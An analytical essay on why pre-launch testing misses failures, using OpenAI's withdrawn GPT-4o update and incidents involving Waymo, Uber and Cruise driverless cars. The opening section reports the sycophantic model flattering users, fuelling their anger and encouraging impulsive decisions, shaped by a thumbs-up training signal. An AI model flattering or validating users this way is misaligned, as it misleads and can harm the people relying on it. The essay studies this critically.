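In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout was complete. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a frank account of how testing before launch missed the problem.

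Part of the cause of GPT‑4o's sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had combined this signal with several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Although the failure had a combination of causes, it was not a corner case, because ordinary conversations triggered it. OpenAI did not publish how often it occurred, but wrote that the problem was clear after two days of monitoring. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

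OpenAI had tested the update in four ways before launch:

- Standard test sets covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good.
- Safety tests mainly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- Expert testers talked to the model. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem.
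- A small number of real users tried the update in a controlled comparison with the existing version, and they seemed to like it.

OpenAI's trial with real users had roughly the right mix of inputs, unlike a test set that lacks an accent or a foreign brand name. It failed because OpenAI scored it by counting satisfied users, which rewards flattery. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

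OpenAI calls the problem a blind spot in its evaluations, and it also fits this report's definition of one. Grading the model's replies to replayed conversations for sycophancy would probably have revealed it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no test before launch tracked it. The testers' unease was also a warning, but managers overruled it because the scores were good. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on OpenAI's account, considers overruling the testers the biggest mistake. OpenAI agrees that launching was the wrong decision and has promised to let such impressions block a launch even when the scores are good.

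### Two uses of "edge case"

Any accident is unique if described in enough detail. The situation in the Tempe crash is rare when described as "a woman pushing a bicycle across an unmarked part of a fast road at night" but common when described as "a pedestrian outside a crosswalk." A company that calls the crash an edge case may be accurate and still be excusing a design that left out jaywalkers. Koopman's complaint that companies use the term to dismiss embarrassing incidents is about such excuses.

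On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV on her way to school. Blad reports that she had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

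That is a good defence of the braking, but the comparison appears to take the 17 mph as given. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether they keep to the speed limit. A child running out at the wrong moment is a corner case, but double-parked cars are common outside a school in the morning, and a cautious driver might have passed them more slowly. Waymo and its critics can therefore agree on what the child did and still disagree about whether the design was at fault.

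One way to limit the argument is to describe the group only by the features that made the system fail. For the school buses, these were a stopped bus and a car that had calculated it was in the way. The colour of the car and the name of the street are irrelevant. Incidents that fit this description are still common enough that people don't class them as edge cases, according to Tech Brew, a technology news site. For Cruise, the relevant feature is a person under the car after a crash, which is rare even without the details of how she got there. Unlike the Tempe crash, the Cruise incident remains a corner case under either description.

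### What a case report leaves out

A good case report can show how a failure happened. For example, Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, which nobody could have learned from a collision rate. A case report can also identify a missed chance to prevent the failure, such as the unease of OpenAI's testers. But it does not give the failure rate, which developers need to work out the expected harm.

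A count of incidents reveals little about how often a system fails, as the school bus citations show. Suppose "thousands" of encounters a week means 5,000. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, which gives one citation for about every 2,900 encounters. If only a quarter of the encounters were with stopped buses, there was one citation for about every 730 stopped buses. If the police also cited only one violation in ten, the cars drove on too early at about one stopped bus in 73. All three assumptions are guesses, and the last two alone change the estimate by a factor of 40.

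NHTSA began its investigation after a single media report about a car in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that earlier incidents were likely because the fleet drove about two million miles a week. In December, it used *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to ask Waymo how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus. With that number and a complete count of violations, investigators could calculate the rate of violations per encounter.

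Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars are safer around school buses than people are. Judging that claim would also require a rate for human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the Austin bus on 12 January while it was stopped, which suggests human drivers often break this law too, but one stop is not enough for a comparison.

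Incidents also become known only where somebody records them. Austin's school district documented 23 violations by January 2026 with the help of cameras on its buses. A district without cameras might have had as many violations and reported none.

Case reports can't show how many failures the tests prevented. A fault that a developer repairs before launch causes no collision and leads to no investigation. Whether a company's tests catch 99% of serious faults or only half, the record can include only the faults they miss.

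### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In an incident report, this bias can make developers look more careless than they were. Teams deliberately use a similar effect when they run a premortem.

Simulations run after an accident are especially easy to misread. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on and the sensors working perfectly. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This is good evidence that the braking system would have helped, but it doesn't show that a tester in 2017, with thousands of other situations to consider, would have chosen to test this one.

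It is fairer to judge foresight by whether anyone had recorded the danger before the incident. Uber has little excuse, because it was already training its operators to watch for jaywalkers. OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy. NHTSA asked Waymo about the role of its remote assistants on 3 December 2025, almost six weeks before one of them gave the wrong answer in Austin. The recall report on the school buses mentions no comparable warning from before the August release, so it is harder to argue that Waymo ignored one.

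Even a recorded warning may have been less useful than it looks in hindsight. Suppose testers had felt uneasy about eight of OpenAI's last 20 updates, and only one turned out badly. Delaying all eight would have prevented one failure and held up seven good updates. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers' doubts had been unfounded. Without that figure, outsiders can conclude that the company should have looked into this warning, but not that it should delay every update its testers doubt.

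### Learning from live use

OpenAI concluded from the withdrawn update that its tests will never catch everything and that real use helps it notice subtle problems. For example, people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year before. Tests based on the previous year's conversations would have given these requests too little weight.

The opposing view is that waiting for failures exposes users and bystanders to harm. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were picking up and dropping off children. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient. Its vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally.

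Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, add that repairing failures one at a time is slow. They imagine a system with M undiscovered situations in which it fails, all equally common. In each round, a user meets one of the M situations at random. If the system still fails there, the developers succeed in repairing it with probability p. The expected number of rounds until they have repaired everything is

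(M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

With 1,000 situations and p = 0.5, this comes to about 15,000 rounds. The first 900 repairs take about 4,600 rounds and the last 100 take about 10,400, because users rarely run into the few faults that remain. If the situations instead fall into 100 groups of ten with a shared cause, and the developers try to repair a whole group whenever one member fails, the same formula applies with 100 in place of M. They then need about 5,200 rounds, even if only one attempt in ten succeeds.

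The calculation supports looking for the cause behind a failure instead of patching the single case. It doesn't show how to avoid live failures, because the developers still repair each group of failures only after one has occurred in live use. Chang and colleagues also propose listing the conditions a task involves and testing each one, which could find failures before launch, but the formula doesn't cover this testing.

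Their main example is also weak. They describe a driving system involved in a fatal crash with a parked fire truck in 2023 and a dangerous incident with a school bus in 2025, and argue that a general repair for stopped public service vehicles would have prevented the second. They infer from the absence of later reports about fire trucks that the developer had patched only that case. General rules can also cause failures. Waymo's cars passed school buses because of a rule about not holding up any priority vehicle.

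Some uses appear only after launch, but some failures are too dangerous to wait for. Developers can still control how many people are exposed and whether those people have agreed to it. OpenAI plans to offer some ChatGPT updates first to volunteers who want to give feedback. After the Tempe crash, Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. Children getting off a school bus can't choose whether to take part in a trial, which is a strong reason to keep driverless cars away from them until a fix has been shown to work. Waymo could have collected that evidence during school hours with an attentive driver at the wheel.
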